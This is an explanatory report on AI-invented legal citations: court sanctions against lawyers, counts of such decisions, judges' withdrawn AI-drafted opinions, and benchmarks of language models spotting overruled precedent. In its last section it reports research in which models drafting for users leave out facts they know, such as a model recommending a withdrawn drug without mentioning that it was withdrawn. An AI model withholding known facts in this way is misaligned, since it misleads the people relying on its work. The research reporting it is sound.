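In March 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, though the court's schedule of fines put the total at $16,500. Vaquill reports that the court took into account his detailed explanation, his new office procedures, and the fact that he had responded before the schedule existed. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* adds that the presiding judge noted his serious health problems.

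Other courts have no set amount per error, and their penalties don't track the number of errors. The table below applies Oregon's rate of $500 per faulty citation to four other orders, leaving out any charge for quotations.

| Order | Faulty citations | At $500 each | What the court imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | 8 | $4,000 | $5,000 in fines, and one lawyer removed |
| *Lacey* | About 9 | $4,500 | $31,100 in fees, and the briefs struck |
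| *Johnson* | 5 | $2,500 | No fine, but three lawyers disqualified |
| *Withers* | 6 | $3,000 | $8,000 in fines, and four lawyers disqualified |

The largest sums are mostly awards of legal fees, which depend heavily on how long the opposing lawyers worked and what they charged. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida case, one lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 in fees. Vaquill found that only *Couvrette* had a higher total among the US entries in Charlotin's database. A judge can also award less than the lawyers report. When the insurer's lawyers reported nearly $25,000 in fees, Wilner awarded $5,000, which he thought was enough to deter others.

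Manasco rejected fines, writing that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She required the three lawyers to give her order to their clients, opposing counsel and the judge in each of their pending cases. In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) also used publicity as a deterrent, directing each lawyer to send the order and their updated AI policies to local organisations.

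Neither of Oregon's sanction amounts clearly applies to citing an overruled case. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions* defines fabricated authority as nonexistent citations, false quotations, legal claims not reasonably related to the source cited for them, and invented facts. A brief that correctly quotes the overruled part of *Booth v. Maryland* contains none of these. A judge could still call the quotation a false statement of law, but the notice does not mention authority that is no longer good law.

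### Why deleting the citations was no cure

Brigandi had several chances to correct his briefs. In April 2025 the defendants pointed out two nonexistent cases and suggested that AI might have invented them. Three weeks later he filed a notice of errata that did not address the passages relying on those cases. In May he filed a reply brief that cited six more nonexistent cases. After the defendants asked for sanctions, he filed amended briefs without the nonexistent cases and false quotations, but kept the legal claims they had supported. In one place he removed only the quotation marks around an invented passage attributed to the *Restatement of Contracts*, a respected summary of contract law.

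Vaquill quotes Clarke's conclusion that "rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup". Suppose a brief states that juries may not hear about a murder victim's character, and cites an invented case. If the lawyer deletes only the citation, the brief still misstates the law, and the judge can no longer use the citation to discover the problem. To correct the brief, the lawyer has to look for real authority and withdraw the claim if she finds none.

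In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer who replaces an invented case with a real one must also disclose that the first case was a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge and the opposing side have no warning that the rest of the brief may contain similar errors.

Sometimes real authority does support the claim. Butler Snow showed this in its corrected motions and asked Manasco to take it into account. She refused, calling it "a stroke of pure luck", and thought leniency would encourage lawyers to skip the checks whenever they felt sure of the law. Wilner likewise gave no credit in *Lacey* for the AI's account of the law being nearly right.

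### Candour and repetition

Judges have been more lenient with lawyers who admitted their mistakes quickly. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a post on the Washington State bar blog NWSidebar, contrasts *Couvrette* with *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), also in Oregon's federal court. A firm in that case promptly admitted to two AI-generated fake citations and took steps that satisfied the judge. In *Wadsworth*, the lawyers withdrew the motions, paid the other side's fees for opposing them and adopted new safeguards. The judge recommended that others in their position do at least as much, but noted that these lawyers could have acted eight days before his order, when their opponents first raised the possibility of AI.

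Evasion led to harsher sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The discipline included a six-month suspension from practice before that court, which the judges attributed to a "repeated failure of candor". They warned lawyers that "there is no upside to denying the use of generative AI" or to calling a hallucination a typing error.

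Courts have also responded harshly to lawyers who repeated the error after a warning. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports on two cases the court handled together. In one, it fined the party $500 and allowed a corrected filing. In the other, it ordered the plaintiffs to address their false citations. Less than 12 hours later, they filed a declaration citing at least four more nonexistent cases, and the court dismissed their petition.

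Steven Feldman, the most persistent offender here, represented Affable Avenue, one of several defendants in a trademark suit in New York. Judge Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that a lawyer for another defendant emailed Feldman in June 2025 with a list of at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight cases with false quotations. Feldman asked that lawyer to check his replacement brief. He also falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the errors.

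Failla ordered him to explain himself. In his response, he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* a quotation that came from an article about the case. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case. By his own account, he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review and never fully checked the citations himself, although he could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library.

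Judge Failla weighed five factors in Feldman's conduct: bad faith, harm to others, whether the errors formed a pattern, whether he had corrected them, and whether he was likely to repeat them. All five counted against him. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits, and she allowed the other defendant's lawyer to apply for fees from Feldman.

Wilson, one of the visiting lawyers in *Withers*, also repeated her mistake. In January 2026 she told Judge Aycock that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, and Aycock did not believe her. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and that court sanctioned her in April.

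But candour and repetition don't explain every outcome. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the judge found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, had lacked candour, and wrote that this and his position of trust would ordinarily justify serious sanctions. The judge limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professional consequences. Ohio suspended a lawyer indefinitely on 24 November 2026, but partly for other misconduct, so the penalty for false citations alone can't be inferred from that case.

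### What clients lost

Rule 11 bars judges from fining a represented client for the lawyer's unsound legal arguments, but clients can still lose a great deal in other ways. Wilner wrote that Lacey was "clearly not at fault", but she still did not get the documents her lawyers had asked for. In *Withers*, both clients lost their lawyers and their March trial date. In *Johnson*, Manasco removed Lunsford from the case even though Alabama's attorney general still wanted him on it.

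Failla's default judgment was much harsher. She did not find that Affable Avenue had taken part in Feldman's misconduct. She relied on the Supreme Court's rule that clients are bound by what their lawyers do, so the company's remaining remedy may be to sue Feldman.

Clarke also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims in *Couvrette*, but he held the client, Joanne Couvrette, partly responsible. There was unrebutted evidence that she, having often represented herself in other lawsuits, was probably the one who used AI to draft the briefs.

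Wilner argued that lawyers will stop filing invented law if doing so makes their clients lose. This may deter lawyers who care about winning or fear a malpractice claim. But Lacey, the client, had even less chance of preventing the error than the K&L Gates lawyers, who could have asked where the outline came from.

### Deterrence and typical treatment

The large number of cases does not prove, as Manasco thought it did, that fines don't deter, because the cases involve only lawyers who were not deterred. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started checking her citations would not appear in the sanctions orders, and nobody knows how many such lawyers there are.

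The orders also don't show how likely a lawyer is to be caught, which matters as much as the size of the penalty. Oregon's $500 fine would cost a careless lawyer an average of $50 per invented case if courts penalised one in ten, and $450 if they penalised nine in ten.

Repeat offenders are also hard to interpret. Warnings did not stop Feldman and Wilson, and Raja Rajan filed another invented citation after his first fine, in *Bunce*. But a lawyer who reforms after one fine appears in the record only once. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would have to follow everyone sanctioned for a first offence and compare them with similar first offenders whom courts did not sanction.

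The best-known penalties are also a poor guide to what usually happens. Clarke himself called *Couvrette* "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". Milder outcomes may leave no published order, as when a judge ignores a bad citation or an opponent accepts a quiet correction.

Fines are also a poor measure of how much candour helps. Hersh paid $2,500 after evasive answers and Ayala paid $3,000 after honest ones, but their cases were in different courts and involved different errors. The judges' written reasons are better evidence that candour mattered.

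Finally, a lawyer might not pay what a court orders. By 12 June 2026 Brigandi had not paid his $15,500 fine, and Clarke ordered him to explain why the court should not hold him in contempt. Vaquill reports that in July Brigandi asked the court to dismiss the sanctions order and said he had never used AI.

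## How often the errors reach court decisions

In October 2025 the federal courts' central office, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), told the Senate that it had heard of incidents in which filings contained AI-invented authority but did not systematically track them nationally. Judges and journalists mostly rely on a database that Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, began in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 decisions from around the world.

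### What Charlotin counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

He makes some exceptions to his rule that a court must have found or implied reliance on hallucinated material, including one for a Scottish employment tribunal's judgment of December 2025. Bloggers alleged that AI had made up quotations in the judgment. The tribunal issued a correction but denied that AI was the cause.

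Charlotin's list has an entry for each decision, so one incident can count twice, as in *Russell v. Mells*, a Florida appeal with two entries. Many entries involve no penalty. Of the 50 listed for 3 to 15 December 2025, 16 record a warning, nine record no outcome, and eight give a sum of money. Two of the 50 mention overturned case law, and in both the filer had no lawyer and had also cited something fabricated.

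Willison (2025) reported 116 decisions in the database on 25 May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of that December. On 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill found that 885 of the US entries (59%) came from people representing themselves and 587 (39%) from lawyers. The lawyers' entries numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

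Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin's worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

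Part of the fall may be due to decisions being added late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for earlier years, but the database listed only 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin added more than 200 of the older ones after 2025 ended. The third quarter would need only 86 late additions to match the first quarter's current count, though the first quarter may gain some too. The pace of additions also depends on how much work one man can do. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six cases a day, Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

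The evidence on whether models have improved is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. The rate fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the mid-2024 rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer versions also put more citations in each document. The test stopped at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show whether the models of 2026 are better.

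Liu and colleagues also concluded that hallucinated filings were growing steadily. Their graph shows a cumulative total, which can't go down even when new cases become rarer.

A lower count could also mean that errors have shifted from fake cases to false claims and quotations, which *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes as hard to discover.

### Two publishers' counts

Westlaw and Lexis put a notice on any decision that discusses suspected AI-generated citations. A librarian searched for those notices on 5 June 2026, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the results beside Charlotin's US figures from the start of that month:

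| Courts | Charlotin | Lexis | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | About 720 | 673 | 645 |
| State or territorial | About 340 | 216 | 152 |
| Total | 1,058 | 889 | 797 |

The three counts nearly agree for federal courts, where Westlaw's is 90% of Charlotin's. For state courts, Westlaw's is only 45% of Charlotin's. The most likely reason is that many state rulings never reach the publishers, whereas Charlotin accepts referrals and includes bodies such as California's Public Employment Relations Board.

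The search method probably missed some decisions too, because Lexis was replacing its old notice with one that users could not yet search for, and Westlaw had changed its wording within the previous month or so. The publishers' criteria also differ from Charlotin's. A publisher may flag a decision for mentioning a fake case from another lawsuit, which would not by itself qualify the decision for Charlotin's list.

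The lists have similar totals but may contain different decisions. Matching them would give an estimate of how many decisions they miss. For example, if 800 of the 889 Lexis decisions were also in Charlotin's database, that would suggest that he finds about 90% of such decisions and that the true US total in June was nearer 1,180 than 1,058. The estimate would be too low if both lists tended to miss the same obscure rulings.

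Even a complete list of decisions would miss errors that no judge wrote about. Stanford CIS's analysis of the lawyers' entries left out an attorney whom judges had grilled about hallucinations at oral argument, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

### From a count to a rate

To turn any of these counts into an error rate, researchers would need to know how many filings people drafted with AI. Only partial estimates of that number exist, mostly for people without lawyers.

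*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases. The share filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. Among complaints not written on a court form, 13.9% had the style of AI drafting, after subtracting the share of older complaints that would match that style by chance. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found a similar rise in self-representation, from 11% to 16.8%. In a random sample of 1,600 court documents, the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

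The recorded cases appear to be few compared with the possible total. Self-represented plaintiffs have filed about 6,400 federal civil cases a quarter since ChatGPT appeared. If 13.9% of those involved an AI-drafted complaint, that would make about 3,600 a year, against 885 US decisions about self-represented filers in the database's whole history. This estimate is rough because the 13.9% comes from only two categories of case. The gap could mean that most AI-drafted complaints contain no fake authority, or that judges seldom check. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and a judge who can dismiss a complaint on other grounds has little reason to look up its citations.

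The lack of an error rate matters to the argument over whether sanctions deter lawyers. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) said the problem was getting worse, citing the 239 cases involving US lawyers that Charlotin listed at the time.

The growth in lawyers' entries is real enough. At the pace of the year to October, 2026 would end with about 466, or 2.25 times the total for 2025. But that number depends on how many briefs lawyers draft with AI, how often they file one with an unchecked error, and how often a judge notices and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose that AI-drafted briefs doubled, that judges and Charlotin together caught 50% more of the bad ones, and that lawyers became 25% less likely to file an error:

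2 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 2.25

The count would then have grown exactly as it did while deterrence was working.

AI use has spread. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain a doubling of cases, but the survey figures don't measure how many briefs each user drafted. Detection has almost certainly improved too, because judges who have read about fake citations know what to look for. Comparisons with 2023 and 2024 are even less reliable, because Charlotin had to find decisions from those years retrospectively.

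The counts therefore don't show that sanctions have failed, and the fall in 2026 doesn't show that they have worked.

### Fake cases inside real opinions

A judge who describes a fake case puts its name and citation into a real opinion. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel attached the text of the invented *Varghese* decision as an appendix, watermarked "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY".

Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text anyway and turned its citations into links that led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had removed the text, added a disclaimer and inserted the fake decision as an image, according to UNC Law Library.

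Westlaw now adds an editor's note to opinions that contain unverified citations, usually within a day or two. The note explains that the citations probably came from AI tools used by a party or lawyer and that links are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new Shepard's signal for these opinions, a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark, above a similar notice. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it, with separate descriptions for an invented citation, an invented name on a real citation, a false quotation and a false holding.

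Removing the links also addresses a less obvious mistake. A fake case often has the volume and page number of a real one, and both services had occasionally linked the fake name to the real decision. A reader who saw a working link might have taken it as proof that the fake case existed.

So far, other courts have not relied on *Varghese* as an authority. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Shepard's and 265 times according to KeyCite. Only one other court, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian*, had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of a hallucination.

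### Errors in judges' own opinions

The warnings depend on someone recognising that the authority is fake. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions in which AI errors were part of the court's own reasoning.

The first was Julien Neals in New Jersey. On 30 June he refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July a defence lawyer sent him a list of errors, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* sets out. The opinion attributed invented quotations to earlier decisions and misstated the outcomes of three. For example, it relied on *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* (2024) for a doctrine under which courts assume that executives know about problems with their main products, but the court in *Dang* had rejected the plaintiffs' arguments under that doctrine and dismissed their complaint. The opinion also quoted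 the defendants as making two statements that nobody had alleged they made.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter for the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his rules. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but someone docketed this one by mistake before any review. He withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyer's letter and issued a new one in August, again refusing to dismiss the case.

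The June opinion had been public for just over three weeks. In that time, plaintiffs in another securities lawsuit had submitted it to their court as supporting authority. They agreed to withdraw it only after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors.

The second judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to MeriTalk, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the lawsuit. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that it too was an early draft that had skipped review. He replaced it on 23 July, after the defendants asked for a correction. A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case.

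In both courts, the parties found the errors. Neither draft went through the usual review, so the incidents don't show whether that review would have caught them. Two withdrawn decisions also don't show how often judges make such mistakes. A losing party can challenge a false citation, but its lawyer may hesitate to tell a judge who is still deciding the case that his opinion contains invented quotations.

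Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so nobody would rely on them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for the explanations, was concerned that this hid what had happened. Grassley (2025) complained that Neals's August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote saying that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but the footnote does not mention AI or identify the errors. Anyone who wants to know which statements were wrong has to find the defence lawyer's letter, which has the original opinion attached as an exhibit.

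## Can language models recognise overruled precedent?

To warn a lawyer that a later case partly overruled *Booth v. Maryland*, a language model has to find *Payne v. Tennessee* and read it correctly. Most controlled tests measure only the reading, because the researchers give the model the later decision. A model can therefore do well on these tests and still miss the overruling if it has to find *Payne* itself.

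### Early tests

LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks that Guha and colleagues published in 2023, includes one on overruling. The model reads a single sentence from an opinion and answers whether the sentence overrules an earlier case. Demir and Canbaz object that a single sentence leaves out the context of the case. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on LegalBench for Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and got overall scores between 76.8% and 84.3%. Those scores are averages over all 162 tasks, so they show almost nothing about how well the models recognise overruling.

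Dahl and colleagues tested memory instead in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They gave the models no documents and asked, among other things, in what year a given Supreme Court case was overruled. They also asked the models to state a case's main holding from its citation. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of the answers about holdings by hand and could confirm only 42. They were collecting examples of misrepresented cases, so the sample may be worse than average. However well a model is trained, it also cannot remember a decision issued after its training data ends.

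### Reading a whole opinion

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models entire opinions in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* They took 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work by the Congressional Research Service. In each pair, a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling the earlier case. They left out cases that the Court had only limited, distinguished or discredited, so the overrulings in their set should be the easiest to recognise.

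The models received the full text of the later decision, including any concurring and dissenting opinions. Half of these texts were longer than 17,607 words. For *Payne*, the three tasks would be:

1. Name the case or cases that *Payne* overruled.
2. Did *Payne* overrule *Booth*? (The correct answer is always "true".)
3. Did *Booth* overrule *Payne*? (The correct answer is always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.)

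In the second and third tasks, the model could also answer "unknown". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

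In the first task, an answer counted as correct only if it named every case that the opinion had overruled. One model failed on *Payne* because it named *South Carolina v. Gathers*, the other precedent that *Payne* overruled, but left out *Booth*. A lawyer who relied on that answer would have thought *Booth* was still good law. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion only mentioned, or one that did not appear in it. One answer stated that a 1914 decision had overruled a decision from 1925.

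### A wrong answer or no answer

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the second task in different ways. GPT-5 correctly answered "true" for 178 of the 236 pairs, wrongly answered "false" for 55, and answered "unknown" for only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "true" for 100, "unknown" for 131, and gave wrong answers for the other five.

When a model fails to recognise that a case was overruled, "unknown" is a safer answer than "false". A lawyer who gets "unknown" knows she still has to read the later opinion, but "false" means that the later opinion left her case alone, so she may cite it without looking further. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 23% of the overruled cases, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's definite answers were right 95% of the time (100 of 105), compared with 76% for GPT-5 (178 of 233).

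Because of that caution, a lawyer using Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to read more than half of the opinions herself, and she might start ignoring a tool that so often gave no answer.

The comparison also doesn't show how often either model would mistake a valid case for an overruled one. Zhang and colleagues included no opinions that discuss an earlier case without overruling it. The correct answer in the second task was always "true", so a program that printed "true" every time would have scored 100%.

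### Whether the models reasoned shallowly

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models relied on "shallow logical heuristics rather than deep legal comprehension". Their main evidence is that the models were much better at rejecting the reversed claim than at confirming the true one. But anyone can reject the reversed claim by comparing two dates, and a law professor would too. A perfect score on that task therefore shows that a model can compare dates, but isn't evidence about how well it understood the opinion.

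Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also count against this reading. It named the overruled cases correctly for 173 opinions, but confirmed the overruling for only 100 when the question supplied the name. So for at least 73 opinions, it could name the overruled case but did not confirm the overruling. Too much caution, caused by the wording of the question or the option to answer "unknown", is a more likely explanation for these than a failure to understand the opinion.

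Length might explain some failures. The paper lists GPT-5 with an input limit of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. English text usually has about 1.3 tokens per word, so the longest opinion, at 116,455 words, would be roughly 151,000 tokens. That exceeds the limit, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how they handled texts that were too long. However, the median opinion is only about 23,000 tokens, so the limit can have affected few of the 236.

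Context limits cannot explain the scores near zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepts a million tokens and Qwen3 about 262,000, both more than any of the opinions needed. Yet Qwen3 named the overruled cases for only five of the 236 opinions, even though each opinion states what it overrules. It did almost perfectly on the one task that requires no reading. This pattern would fit the opinions not having reached the model properly, though the model could also have lost track of the question in a long text. Until someone repeats the test, the scores near zero are weak evidence about what these models understood.

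GPT-5 also did worse on older overrulings. It named the overruled cases for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of the 17 earliest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old-fashioned legal language. GPT-5 may also have answered partly from memory, which would favour recent overrulings because its training data probably contained far more discussion of them. Repeating the test with invented case names would help to separate the two explanations.

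### Sorting kinds of negative treatment

Few later opinions explicitly overrule an earlier case. Demir and Canbaz tested whether models could also label milder treatments, using the 239 relationships from Hellyer's citator audit for which they had the later opinion. They asked four models to sort these relationships into five categories, and then into the finer labels that citators use.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the five categories, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the fine labels, with 67.7%. But a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. A small version of Qwen3 scored below that when its prompt included worked examples.

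The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did in each category. The category counts add up to more than 239 because some relationships had two acceptable labels.

| Category | Severity | Relationships | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (overruled, reversed or similar) | 5 | 30 | 21 |
| Criticised or questioned | 4 | 49 | 27 |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 124 |
| Conflict noted | 2 | 16 | 12 |
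| Neutral citation | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The top row matters most for a validity check. Of 30 invalidated precedents, the model found 21 and missed nine, a recall of 70%. It applied the label 25 times, four of them wrongly, so its precision was 84%. With only 30 examples, the true recall could plausibly be from about 52% to 83%. In a few of the nine misses, a second label may also have been acceptable.

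Four false alarms among the 209 other relationships is a rate of about 2%. At that rate, a case that is still good law and has 500 later citations would have around ten false reports of invalidation. The real number might be lower, because most later citations are routine and may be easier to classify. Only ten of the 239 relationships in the test were neutral, which is too few to tell.

A model and a citator raised the same false alarm about at least one case, *Kail v. Heckler*. A lawyer who uses a model to double-check a citator therefore can't assume that their errors are independent.

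### Weighing errors by severity

Accuracy treats all errors alike, although mistaking an overruled case for a neutral one is much worse than confusing "criticised" with "questioned". Demir and Canbaz therefore used the severity scores in the table to measure how far each answer was from the correct one. They describe the measure in words. As a formula, it is:

average severity error = (|p₁ − c₁| + |p₂ − c₂| + … + |p_N − c_N|) ÷ N

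Here *p* is the severity of the label the model predicted, *c* is the severity of the correct label, and *N* is the number of relationships. A correct answer adds nothing to the sum, while calling an overruled case "criticised" adds 1 and calling it neutral adds 4.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average severity error on the five categories, at 0.39. Its 50 wrong answers totalled about 94 points, so they were off by nearly two steps on average. The measure can rank models differently from accuracy. GPT-5-mini was right more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro with worked examples (76.0% against 73.3%), but its average severity error was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51).

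The measure ignores the direction of an error, which is a weakness when checking whether a case is still good law. A model gets an error of 2 whether it labels an overruled case "distinguished" or a distinguished case "overruled". The first mistake can put an overruled case into a brief, while the second may only take a lawyer a few extra minutes of reading. A better score for validity checks would penalise missed overrulings more heavily.

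These results don't show that the models could replace a citator. GPT-5-mini's 32% error rate on the fine labels is close to the 33% failure rate that Hellyer found for Shepard's, but Shepard's also had to find the later opinions. Demir and Canbaz gave each model the later opinion, or just part of it. In describing the experiment, they say the models read only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but in their section on limitations they say the models were given the full text. If they used selected paragraphs, the models didn't have to find the right passage either.

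### Finding and reading with newer models

All the models in these two studies date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. More recent tests suggest that precise reading is still difficult. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real legal citations and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited source supported the claim. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when Verma substituted a different case, but only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs when he changed just the page number within the right case. Even at a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs.

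The models that missed these errors accepted pages that were on the right topic but did not support the claim. Verma did not test overrulings, but the same mistake would matter when a case is only partly overruled. *Payne* and *Booth* both concern victim impact evidence, and a model that recognises only the topic could not tell that *Payne* left in place *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the sentence.

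*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested finding and reading sources together. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. The models worked as agents, with web search and access to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. An answer passed only if it met every criterion the lawyers had set and its cited sources passed a check.

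The average pass rate was 29.0% on the 42 questions about the validity of a precedent, slightly above the 27.2% for all questions. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the full set. The average pass rate was only 20.4% on questions that required agents to compare or reconcile several authorities. This suggests that agents may struggle to recognise overrulings by implication, where no court has announced that two decisions conflict.

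An agent could identify an overruling and still fail the question on another criterion, so the 29% pass rate doesn't show how often the agents missed overrulings. The questions had 9.4 criteria on average, and an agent that met each criterion 88% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 30% of such questions (0.88^9.4). Measuring how often agents miss an overruling would require scoring that criterion separately.

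Performance on the benchmark depends heavily on finding the law. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.9% of all questions with tools and 8.7% without them, and every model with tools did better than every model without them. But more searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 and passed 42.9%. Based on the records of individual runs, Drozdov and colleagues attribute the stronger agents' results to reading and verifying authorities instead of searching repeatedly.

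### Why finding is hard to automate

An agent with free tools has no citator. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law. The agent has to search for later decisions, work out which ones matter and read them. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose designers decided against searching all case law, partly because the results could include decisions that are no longer good law. They cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and call automatic detection of overturned cases an "unresolved research problem". Their tool instead searches past briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

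Statutes may be easier than precedent. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes, including some about amendments made after the models' training data ended. Without access to outside sources, the models did badly on those questions and applied the old rules. Web search helped inconsistently, and made models favour the newest version of a statute even when an older one governed the facts. The best results came from software that worked out the relevant date and retrieved only the version in force on that date.

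That solution works because a database can store the start and end dates of each version of a statute. A court opinion comes with no end date, so someone such as a citator editor has to read *Payne* and record its effect on *Booth* before software can filter out the overruled part.

Few benchmarks test whether models recognise overruled precedent. Liu and colleagues' test of citation checking covers five types of error, but overruled cases are not among them. *NitiBench+* (2026) audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that existing ones could measure only knowledge of current law. In the Thai courts it studied, 50.7% of 156,650 decisions cited law that had since changed. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that evaluators should check whether each authority exists, supports the claim and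 was current on the date of the analysis.

### Drafting with a case the model knows is dead

Even a model that knows a case is overruled may not tell the user. Chen and colleagues describe a test with 401 scenarios involving overruled cases. The user tells the model to draft a passage relying on the case, without asking whether it is still good law. To pass, the model must identify the case as overruled and then either decline or explain why the user can't rely on it. The researchers combine the results with those of other tests in a "robustness" score, which ranged from 38.1% to 78.2% across ten models, so the score for overruled cases alone is unclear.

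*To Whom Do Language Models Align?* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 7,136 legal and medical scenarios, gives a reason to expect trouble. The models upheld professional standards when users asked for advice, but often failed to when users asked them to carry out a task, such as drafting, with the same content. The most common failure was leaving out facts that the models demonstrably knew. In one medical scenario, a model noted in its reasoning that a drug was no longer on the market, then recommended it without mentioning this.

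## Tests of legal research tools, citation checkers and their users

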